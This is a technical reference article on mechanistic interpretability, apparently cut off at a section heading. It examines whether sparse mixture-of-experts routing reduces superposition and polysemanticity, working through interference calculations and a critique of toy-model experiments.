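# Whether sparse expert routing reduces superposition and polysemanticity

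## What are superposition, polysemanticity and expert routing?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It is the leading explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Both hinder mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because a unit that responds to unrelated things is hard to describe and reason about. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, now the dominant design for large language models, split part of the network into many smaller networks called experts and run only a few of them on each piece of text. Designers chose this arrangement to save computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) investigates the open empirical question of whether it also makes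 the network easier to interpret.

### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and declined to commit to any. A feature also doesn't have to match a human category. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require only that a concept be a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

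Researchers agree more on how networks store features. The numbers a layer produces for a given input, called its activations, form a vector. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Taking the inner product of the vector with a feature's direction reads that feature back. The hypothesis may not hold for everything that real networks represent.

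Suppose a network represents $n$ features as directions in a space with $m$ dimensions. If $n \le m$, the directions can all be at right angles, so that reading one feature picks up nothing from the others. If $n > m$, some directions must overlap, and the network is in superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that one active feature adds a false signal to the reading of another.

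The smallest interesting case puts three features in a plane, so that $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, with directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two directions is −1/2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. Suppose only one feature is active, with value 1. Reading along its own direction returns 1, and reading along each of the other two returns −1/2, which is interference. A ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference, so the plane can hold three features without error when only one is active. With two features active at value 1, each reads as 1 − 1/2, half its true value. With all three active at value 1, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

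Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them. Directions can also overlap less in high-dimensional spaces than in a plane. Among any three unit vectors in a plane, at least one pair has an inner product of 1/2 or more in absolute value. For 10,240 unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the same lower limit on the largest overlap, called the Welch bound, is about 0.03. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together, so rarity matters in high dimensions too.

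Superposition in the strict sense requires features to be recoverable as well as overlapping. Shi and colleagues, who take their definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), require that a single decoder recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. If features overlap too much to be recovered, the layer has lost them, and they are not in superposition.

### Why polysemanticity is not the same thing

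A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. For polysemanticity, Barez and colleagues also require that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and that intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. This result does not establish why short explanations so rarely fit.

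Superposition would be one reason for polysemanticity, since with more features than neurons, some neuron must help represent more than one feature. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that polysemanticity does not imply superposition. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, and each feature lies along the axis of its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the directions remain at right angles, so the features do not interfere and rotating back recovers each of them perfectly.

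Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Training may find a solution that works well but mixes features, or a neuron may represent two properties that usually occur together. Sometimes the computation itself requires mixing features. For example, a network can multiply two inputs $x$ and $y$ by subtracting the square of $x - y$ from the square of $x + y$ and dividing by four. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, even though there are only two features and enough neurons for each to have its own.

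Papers on MoE models do not always keep this distinction, so the same word in two abstracts can refer to different measurements. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) study toy networks in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, and explain that neurons can still be polysemantic when features are orthogonal. Herbst and colleagues instead measure neurons and infer from them how much superposition there is.

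Asking what a neuron responds to assumes that individual coordinates of a model's internal vectors are meaningful. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In theory, one could rotate this vector and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave identically. The residual stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask what any one of them responds to. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is different because an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before that step would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for these axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to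 line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

In real residual streams, some coordinates stand out more than theory predicts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalizes its updates one coordinate at a time.

### How an MoE layer works

A transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. A dense model uses all of the block's parameters for every token. An MoE layer replaces the block with $E$ experts, each a smaller feed-forward network with $m$ hidden units, and runs $k$ of them on each token. As in the triangle example, $m$ is the number of dimensions available to hold features, which here are the expert's hidden units. *Outrageously Large Neural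 Networks* (2017) introduced the sparsely gated version of this layer, with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which run on each example.

For one token, the layer does the following.

1. The router, a linear map, turns the token's residual vector $x$ into $E$ scores, one for each expert. A softmax converts the scores into positive weights $g_1(x), \dots, g_E(x)$ that sum to one.
2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set $T(x)$, and skips the others.
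3. Each expert in $T(x)$ reads the whole of $x$, computes its $m$ hidden activations, and maps them to an output vector $f_i(x)$ as wide as the residual stream.
4. The layer multiplies each output by the expert's weight and adds the results:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

The model then adds the sum $y$ to the residual stream. Some designs apply the softmax only to the $k$ highest scores. The ratio $k/E$ measures routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing.

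In most current models, the hidden activations come from SwiGLU, a gated unit that applies two linear maps to $x$, passes one result through a smooth activation function, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Herbst and colleagues call the entries of that product the expert's neurons. The entries of the output $f_i(x)$ are not neurons in this sense, because the output is added to the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that every selected expert in a standard MoE adds its contribution to the same coordinates of that stream, so even two experts with quite different specialities can interfere with each other.

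Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get little training. When Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a model without any correction in *OLMoE*, its first MoE layer sent all tokens to one expert. Later a second expert began to receive some, while the rest stayed largely unused. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. For each expert it multiplies the fraction of tokens routed there by the average weight that the router gives that expert, sums over the experts, and multiplies by $E$. With $k = 1$ the result is 1 when the load is perfectly even and $E$ when a single expert receives every token. *Switch Transformers* (2021) tested coefficients for this penalty from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, the value that Muennighoff and colleagues also use. The penalty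 pushes towards equal use of the experts even if the data don't fall into equal parts, and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this can keep experts from specializing.

### Total and active parameters

An MoE has two parameter counts because it does not use most of its experts on any one token. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses on one token. Muennighoff and colleagues' model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 64 experts in each layer and selects 8 of them, with $m = 1{,}024$. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the model has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 wide. Each expert has three 2,048 by 1,024 matrices, or about 6.3 million parameters. Across all layers, the experts have about 6.4 billion parameters, of which 0.8 billion are used on a given token. Adding attention and the other parts outside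 the experts gives 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters.

A dense model with the same number of active parameters would have one feed-forward block of 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 hidden units in each layer. Muennighoff and colleagues trained such a model for comparison. One could also compare OLMoE with a dense model of 6.9 billion parameters, which has as many total parameters but does far more computation per token. "A dense model of the same size" could mean either, and a difference in interpretability between OLMoE and one of them may shrink or vanish when OLMoE is compared with the other.

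### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Experimenters choose the features in a toy network and can inspect their directions, but they don't know a trained language model's features in advance and have to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates features without labels. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero for any input, and learns to reconstruct the original vector from them. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

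A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to distinguish activations on inputs with a concept chosen by the researcher from activations on inputs without it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Success also doesn't rule out superposition, because in the triangle, with every active feature at value 1, a threshold of 1/4 on the reading along one feature's direction detects that feature correctly in every combination except all three at once. A $k$-sparse probe therefore restricts the classifier to a few neurons. This $k$ is unrelated to the router's $k$.

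### Four places to ask the question

Whether routing makes a model less tangled depends on where in the model one looks. Within an expert, superposition concerns whether the expert represents more features than its $m$ dimensions and how much the features' directions overlap. The expert's neurons are polysemantic if they respond to more than one concept. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the rotated pair of features, where every neuron is polysemantic.

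An expert is a larger unit than a neuron, and it is monosemantic if one description covers what it does. An expert with one neuron that responds only to closing brackets and another that responds only to French verbs would be polysemantic, even though both neurons are monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts in trained models are not like this, because the router sends each one a related family of tokens. That is an empirical claim, which may be true but does not follow from the neurons being monosemantic.

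Finally, routing can also be described as monosemantic or polysemantic, based on why the router chooses a particular expert for a token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, call routing monosemantic if a single concept or domain explains it, and polysemantic if only a collection of them does. Typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, far fewer than the topics and constructions found in text, so many of these must share an expert, and those that do may be unrelated. As Herbst and colleagues point out, an expert can also be selected for a token and then output a vector close to zero. A router could therefore send an expert many unrelated kinds of token even if the expert contributed substantially on only one kind.

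## Why might routing reduce superposition?

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that MoE models would have less superposition than dense ones. Their argument, made briefly near the end of their paper on toy models, is about which parts of a model use compute. Chaudhari and colleagues later added a second argument, about which features compete for the same space. The first argument gives a real but limited reason to expect less superposition. The strength of the second depends on which dense model the MoE is compared with.

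### Sparse features and dense computation

A dense layer computes every neuron on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature takes as much computation as any other but is useless on most tokens. In superposition, several rare features share the same neurons, which makes those neurons useful on more tokens.

A model with a fixed number of neurons can gain a great deal by making features share them. Elhage and colleagues argue, however, that the real constraint is computation, which rises with the number of neurons only because dense layers run all of them. Neurons specific to German don't need to run on French text. A model that can skip them can have more neurons for the same computation, so it gains less from making features share.

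The argument is clearest in the limiting case where a model uses compute only for the neurons that activate. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs. A neuron that represents both activates 1.99 times per 100 inputs on average, while two dedicated neurons activate a total of 2 times. Splitting the shared neuron therefore uses only about 0.5% more compute. All of the extra compute is used on the one input in 10,000 where both features are active, and there the two features would have interfered with each other in the shared neuron.

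Elhage and colleagues think this limit is probably too optimistic. They also mention preliminary comparisons in which dedicated neurons reduced the loss more for each activation than superposition did, although superposition became just as good asymptotically. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no protocol or figures for these comparisons. They also found no direct empirical test of the prediction about MoE models, although the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues come close to one.

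Real MoE layers are far from the limit because they run whole experts at a time. With an even load, each of OLMoE's experts runs on one token in eight, along with all of its neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a person with a modest public presence comes up less than once in a million tokens. In a dense layer, a neuron dedicated to a feature that occurs once in a million tokens runs a million times for each time it is needed. In OLMoE it still runs 125,000 times.

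Capacity theory gives a way to express the same point from the expert's side. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) define the capacity of feature $i$, with direction $w_i$, as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and a feature that the layer doesn't represent has capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues solved for the best allocation of capacity in a small model with quadratic activations and independent features. It depends on how much each feature matters to the loss and on the feature's kurtosis, which is its average fourth power after centring it and scaling its variance to 1. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, every feature gets either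 a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and this range spans a factor of (kurtosis − 1)/2 in importance.

A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3 when it is active on less than about 21% of inputs. At 1%, the kurtosis is about 98, so sharing extends over a factor of about 49 in importance. In an expert that runs on one token in eight, a feature can be active at most eight times as often as in the whole layer, which raises 1% to at most 8%. At 8%, the kurtosis is about 10.6 and the factor is about 5. In this model, routing would therefore narrow the range of features worth storing in superposition without eliminating it. Some features would gain their own dimension, and others would disappear from the expert. The numbers depend on quadratic activations and on independence between features, which routing tends to break,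 but the direction agrees with Elhage and colleagues' prediction.

### Dividing the features among experts

Chaudhari and colleagues accept the compute argument and add a geometric one. They argue that a feature in an MoE layer can interfere only with other features in the same expert, whereas a feature in a dense layer can interfere with any other in the layer. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the feature directions, the entries of $W^\top W$ are their overlaps. A dense layer has one large overlap matrix, while an MoE layer has a small one for each expert and no overlap between experts. They conclude that far fewer features can interfere with any given feature, so experts are under less pressure to pack features together.

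A dense layer can also separate features this way. Scherlis and colleagues show that whenever an embedding uses all its capacity, the features fall into blocks and interfere only with others in the same block. Their quadratic model always had a single block, but Elhage and colleagues found many small ones in their ReLU networks, such as pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Routing adds the ability to leave some blocks out of the computation. In a transformer, however, the separation between experts is incomplete, because all the selected experts write to the same residual stream.

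Some evidence suggests that division helps even without a router. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a partly trained network into several smaller ones that read separate parts of the input, while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. In one task, the network had to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully on. The original eight-neuron network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the inputs of each group stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

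The random split helps because two groups can collide in a neuron only if it reads all eight of their inputs. When each half reads a random half of the inputs, the probability of this is about 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of the original. The gains shrank as the original network became wider relative to the task. The result doesn't transfer directly to MoE layers, because each expert reads the whole residual vector. The split network also has more neurons than the original, so the result doesn't show whether splitting helps when the total number of neurons stays the same.

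### An estimate of the interference

A simple calculation can separate these effects. It is this reference's own estimate, not a published result. Suppose a layer represents $n$ features as random directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and has value 1 when active. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

$$f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

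where $f_i$ is the true value and the sum is interference. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, and positive and negative overlaps are equally likely. The variance of the interference is therefore $(n-1)p/m$, or about $np/m$. This is the expected number of active features divided by the number of dimensions.

With $n = 1{,}000$ features and $p = 0.01$, about ten features are active on each input. A dense layer with 100 dimensions then has an interference variance of about 0.1, or a typical error of 0.32 on a reading that should be 0 or 1. If the features are divided among ten experts, each with 100 features and 10 dimensions, the variance inside an expert is 100 × 0.01 / 10, which is again 0.1. Each feature has 99 possible sources of interference instead of 999, but the partition argument omits that each squared overlap is also ten times larger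 on average.

The dense layer and the expert still tie if both pack their features as well as possible. According to the lower bound that Shi and colleagues review, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must sum to at least $n/m - 1$ on average. This is 9 in both cases, so the lowest possible variance is 0.09 in both. The two also tie on capacity. If all features matter equally and the layer uses its full capacity, each feature gets $m/n$ of a dimension, which is one tenth in either case.

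The interference does differ in the number and size of its errors. A reading in the dense layer nearly always contains around ten small errors. In the expert, about 37% of inputs have no other active feature and so no interference, and most of the rest have one or two larger errors. This makes little difference to a simple detector. If a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 1/2, it will wrongly detect an absent feature on about 6% of inputs in both cases.

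If the dense layer instead has only 10 dimensions, the same width as the one expert that runs when $k = 1$, its interference variance is 1,000 × 0.01 / 10 = 1.0, ten times the expert's. The typical error is as large as the signal, and the same detector would be wrong about an absent feature roughly 30% of the time.

However, the expert omits most of the features. It holds 100 of the 1,000, so on average it represents only one of the ten that are active, and the layer's output contains nothing about the other nine. Running all ten experts would include them, but would use as much active width as the 100-dimensional dense layer and produce the same interference.

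A router that always picked the expert with the most active features would capture about 2.7 of the ten, more than a random choice would. Interference on an inactive feature in that expert would rise to about 0.27, because more of its neighbours would be active. Any router that sends an expert inputs on which that expert's features are active similarly reduces omissions but increases interference.

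With enough experts, a layer could avoid both superposition and polysemanticity. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an MoE with a separate expert for every possible set of simultaneously active features, each wide enough to store its set without overlap. This design needs 190 experts for 20 features with two active at a time, but about 2.6 × 10²³ for 1,000 features with ten active at a time. If features occur independently, no practical number of experts can cover all their combinations.

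The estimate also leaves out the filtering that makes superposition work in trained networks. A variance of 0.1 is small next to a reading of 1, but it is about ten times the variance of the feature itself, which is rarely active. Reading the features off linearly would therefore produce more error than assuming they are all always absent. Trained toy models avoid this by using a negative bias to remove small false readings and by arranging directions so that most interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. This works best when one feature is active at a time. An expert with about one active feature is closer to that than a dense layer with ten, so it may have an advantage that the variance doesn't reflect.

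Computation may increase that advantage. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes whether each pair of features is active together, using far fewer neurons than pairs. When one feature of a pair is active, the bound on the error grows with the square of the number of features active at once and shrinks only with the square root of the width, apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing both the number of active features and the width by ten would reduce the bound about 32-fold. The bound is for very large problems and a network built by hand, so this factor does not predict the effect in trained experts. It does suggest that a layer can gain more from having fewer features active at once than it loses by being narrower. But a dense layer whose neurons formed separate blocks would have the same benefit.

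### Features that occur together

Features in text are correlated. A passage of computer code activates many features of code and few of poetry, and a router can use this pattern to choose an expert. Suppose the 1,000 features form ten clusters of 100. Each input involves one cluster, chosen with equal probability, and each feature in that cluster is active with probability 0.1. Each feature is still active on 1% of inputs, and about ten are active at a time, but they now all belong to the same cluster. If each expert represents one cluster and the router always selects the right expert, that expert represents every active feature.

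Inside that expert, however, the interference variance is 100 × 0.1 / 10 = 1.0, or 0.9 with the best packing. With random directions, the 100-dimensional dense layer still has a variance of 0.1, and training can improve on that. Elhage and colleagues found that dense toy models tend to put features that occur together nearly at right angles, even when the model as a whole is in superposition. Because 100 dimensions have room for 100 perpendicular directions, the dense layer could store each cluster without internal interference and reuse the same dimensions for the other nine. The active features would then disturb only the readings of features from absent clusters, with a variance of 0.1.

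A dense layer with 10 dimensions doesn't have that room. It matches the expert within the cluster that is present, but it also produces false readings, with a variance of 1.0, for the 900 features in the other clusters. The expert produces none, because those features belong to experts that didn't run. The table gives the interference variance for each layer, assuming the best packing.

| Layer | Independent features | Independent active features represented | Clustered features, present cluster | Clustered features, absent clusters |
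|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100 dimensions | 0.09 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One of ten experts, 10 dimensions | 0.09 | about 1 of 10 | 0.9 | none |
| Dense, 10 dimensions | 0.99 | 10 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

One could also spread each cluster over all the experts, with ten features in each. The interference inside an expert would then fall back to about 0.1, because only about one of its features would be active at a time. With $k = 1$, though, the layer would again omit about nine of every ten active features. Separating features that occur together therefore reduces interference but increases omissions. Lasy and colleagues emphasize the reduced interference as a reason for routers to send unrelated topics to the same expert.

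### Equal total width or equal active width

Comparing an MoE with a dense layer at equal active width favours routing. If both run the same number of hidden units on each token, the MoE has $E/k$ times as many in total (ten times in the example and eight times in OLMoE), so the same features can spread over more dimensions. At equal total width, the MoE loses this advantage. Routing then leaves the average interference unchanged if features are independent and increases it if features that occur together share an expert. The MoE still uses less computation, since in the example it runs only a tenth of its width on each token.

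Even at equal active width, the reduction depends on the number of features staying fixed, which training does not guarantee. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy models many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so each dimension still held as many as before. In the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, the least important features get no capacity, but some would receive it if more were available. An MoE could likewise use its extra dimensions for features that the smaller dense layer left out, which would make it a better model without reducing superposition.

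Theory about computation makes this more plausible. The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a much stricter limit on computing new ones. They consider a network that can produce any chosen list of $F$ outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of input features is active. The network's parameters have to specify the list, which takes on the order of $F \log F$ bits. An MoE with ten times as many parameters as a dense layer could therefore compute nearly ten times as many features before reaching the limit, while one with the same total parameters would face the same limit as the dense layer. The limit applies to networks that must handle every such list, so a network specialized for one task may need fewer parameters.

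If a trained MoE shows less superposition than a dense model of equal active width, the extra dimensions could therefore explain the whole difference. A reduction relative to a dense model of equal total width would need another cause, such as features being less rare on the tokens an expert receives, or the expert not representing some features.

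## What do toy models of routed experts show?

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether routing reduces superposition by replacing the hidden layer of a dense toy network with routed experts. Elhage and colleagues had used the dense network to demonstrate superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in the experts than in a dense network of the same total width. But the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately, and at least part of the reduction in superposition seems to come from experts storing fewer features.

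### The dense network and its phase changes

The dense network compresses a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ hidden dimensions and then tries to recover the list. Each value is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

and training minimizes the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

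Without the ReLU, the network would keep only the $m$ most important features, however rare they were. With the ReLU, it does the same when all features are always active, but it represents more features as they become rarer. At first it represents the added features in pairs that point in opposite directions, so that the ReLU removes the interference when only one of the pair is active.

A feature can therefore be ignored, share a dimension, or have its own dimension, and the change from one outcome to another can be abrupt. The smallest example has one hidden dimension and two features, the first with importance 1 and the second with importance $r$. The network can store only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

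If the network ignores a feature, its best output is the feature's average, and the expected squared error is the variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Storing both features in opposite directions of length 1, with no bias, causes no error when at most one is active. When both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected loss is $p^2(1+r)/6$. If the features are equally important, storing both is best when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. With $r = 0.1$, ignoring the second feature is better unless $p$ is below 16%.

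At such a threshold, the two arrangements have equal loss but are quite different, so the best arrangement changes suddenly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with physics. They found it both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks, and found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions.

In larger networks, features in superposition also tend to fall into particular arrangements. Elhage and colleagues calculate each feature's dimensionality, which is algebraically the same as the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues use. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at particular fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model. They also use a simpler measure, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$,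 the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, which is roughly the number of features the network has learned.

### Adding a router

Chaudhari and colleagues give each expert its own matrix $W^e$ and bias $b^e$. The router computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_r x)$, keeps the $k$ highest weights and rescales them to sum to one. Each selected expert then tries to reconstruct all $n$ features, and the layer averages the results using the rescaled weights $g_e$:

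$$x' = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big).$$

The data are of the same kind as for the dense network, and the main comparison uses only the reconstruction loss, without a load-balancing loss.

This layer differs from one in a transformer in ways that affect the result. Its router reads the feature values directly, whereas a transformer's router reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap. The toy layer also has no residual connection, so a feature that the selected experts don't store is missing from the output. In a transformer, it would still be in the residual stream. The toy features are independent, so the router has no groups of related features to learn. The experiment therefore cannot test Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that experts benefit from combining features that rarely occur together.

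### Dense and routed networks of equal total width

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a dense network with 20 features and 6 dimensions, and an MoE with three experts of 2 dimensions each. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs, and importance fell by 30% from one feature to the next. The MoE ran only one expert at a time ($k = 1$), so its features could interfere only within an expert. The two networks represented roughly the same number of features, but features interfered far less inside the experts.

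The feature dimensionalities in each network added up to about 6, so both networks used all their space. If both also stored the same number of features, each once, the average feature had the same fraction of a dimension in both, and the experts could have less interference only by dividing their dimensions more evenly among features. The experts could also have less interference because they stored fewer features.

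The main comparison used 100 equally important features and gave every network 20 hidden dimensions in total. The parameter counts below include the biases and the router, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave out when they call the networks equal in total parameters.

| Network | Experts selected | Dimensions per expert | Active dimensions | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 20 | 20 | 2,100 |
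| 4 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6,000 |

For each network they plotted the number of features per dimension against the rarity of the features. Above 1, the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. For the MoE networks, they calculated it as

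$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} u_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $u_e$ measures how much the router uses expert $e$.

The result for four experts is the easiest to interpret. With $k = 1$ and evenly used experts, $u_e$ is $1/E$, and the formula reduces to the sum of all squared lengths divided by the total width, $Em$, which is the same for the dense network. The MoE can then score lower only if its squared lengths add up to less, which roughly means that its experts store fewer features in total, even when a feature stored in two experts is counted twice. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude instead that the MoE represents the same number of features "but more monosemantically". The MoE could score lower with the same number of features if its busiest experts stored fewer features than the others, which is possible without a load-balancing loss. Otherwise, the MoE does reduce superposition,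 but by leaving features out.

The losses fit that explanation. The dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to its greater superposition. They put the gap at about 0.03 to 0.08 and call it negligible, but whether it is depends on what they averaged. When each feature is active on 10% of inputs, always guessing the average gives a squared error of about 0.031 per feature, or 3.1 over all 100. A gap of 0.03 is small compared with that total but almost as large as the error per feature. They plot the logarithm of an average loss and do not specify which scale the gap refers to.

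Leaving features out doesn't by itself explain the trend from 4 experts to 20, because the loss came closer to the dense network's as the number of features per dimension fell. The formula may exaggerate that fall. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $u_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight after rescaling. The probabilities add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives a proper average over the experts. The rescaled weights already add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ makes the result $k$ times too small. If they used the rescaled weights, the curve should be twice as high for 10 experts and five times as high for 20, with no change for 4.

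Averaging the experts' outputs is a further complication that could justify dividing by $k$. Suppose the router selects five experts with equal weights, and only one of them stores a feature. To reconstruct the feature at full strength, that expert's reading must be five times too large, which requires a squared length of 5. The sum of squared lengths then counts this feature as five, and dividing by $k$ corrects the count. If all five experts store the feature, no correction is needed. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish how much superposition the networks with $k = 2$ and $k = 5$ have. The packing degree defined by Shi and colleagues would avoid the problem, since it counts how many features per dimension a decoder can recover to a stated accuracy.

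The networks with more experts can also encode the input in ways that the measure doesn't capture. The 20-expert network has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense one, because each expert has its own 100 biases and 100 router weights. Its router can choose among up to 15,504 sets of five experts, compared with four choices in the smallest MoE. Each set has different biases, which act as guesses about features that the selected experts don't store. These biases could lower the loss without adding features to the experts' hidden dimensions.

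The comparison also doesn't isolate routing sparsity, the cause given in the paper's abstract. The fraction of experts active, $k/E$, is 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25 in the three MoE networks. The number of experts and their width vary much more, from four experts of width 5 to 20 experts of width 1.

A replication would also need to check that the networks had finished training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the dense experiment with 20 hidden dimensions, including a case with only 20 features, where each can have its own dimension. The first attempt still classified about 82% of the features as being in superposition when each was active on 1% of inputs, because rare features had appeared in too few training batches for their directions to settle. An expert receives only some of the inputs, so it is more exposed to this problem than a dense layer trained for the same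 number of steps. Incomplete training could bias the measure of Chaudhari and colleagues either way, since an unfinished direction may overlap with others or be too short to count as a feature.

### The missing phase changes

Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the number of experts while keeping the active width fixed. They used two or three features, experts with one or two dimensions, $k = 1$, and no more experts than features. They also varied how rare the features were and how important the last one was. For each combination, they trained ten networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

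With one expert (the dense case), the networks had the sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues found. With more experts, gradual changes mostly replaced these boundaries, and one expert tended to store the most important feature on its own. When features were absent from roughly 48% to 70% of inputs, some networks showed an irregular mixture of shared, dedicated and ignored features.

A calculation for two features shows how routing can remove a phase change. Suppose two one-dimensional experts each store one feature, and the router picks the expert whose feature has the larger value. The layer reconstructs a single active feature exactly. When both are active, it loses only the smaller one, whereas a dense network that stores them in opposite directions gets both wrong by the smaller one's value. If the features are equally important, the expected loss is therefore $p^2/6$, compared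 with $p^2/3$ for the dense network. If each expert also outputs the average of the feature it doesn't store, the loss falls to $p^2/6 - p^4/9$. This is lower than the loss of all three dense arrangements at every value of $p$, so the routed layer has no switch like the one at 57%.

However, the two experts have twice the total width of the dense network, and a dense layer with two dimensions would store both features without error. In nearly all of the experiments with fixed active width, the experts together likewise have at least as many dimensions as there are features. The only exception, the MoE with three features and two one-dimensional experts, is also the only case in which Chaudhari and colleagues report mostly discrete changes, though only over part of the range and mixed together. The missing phase changes may therefore result more from the extra dimensions than from routing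 itself.

Noise could also blur a boundary. The loss varied more between neighbouring settings when there were more experts, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to less stable training. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, so "expert 1" may do different jobs at neighbouring settings. It is also unclear whether the training loss included a load-balancing term. The text carries over the earlier set-up, which has none, but a caption mentions one.

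### How the router's initial weights affect the experts

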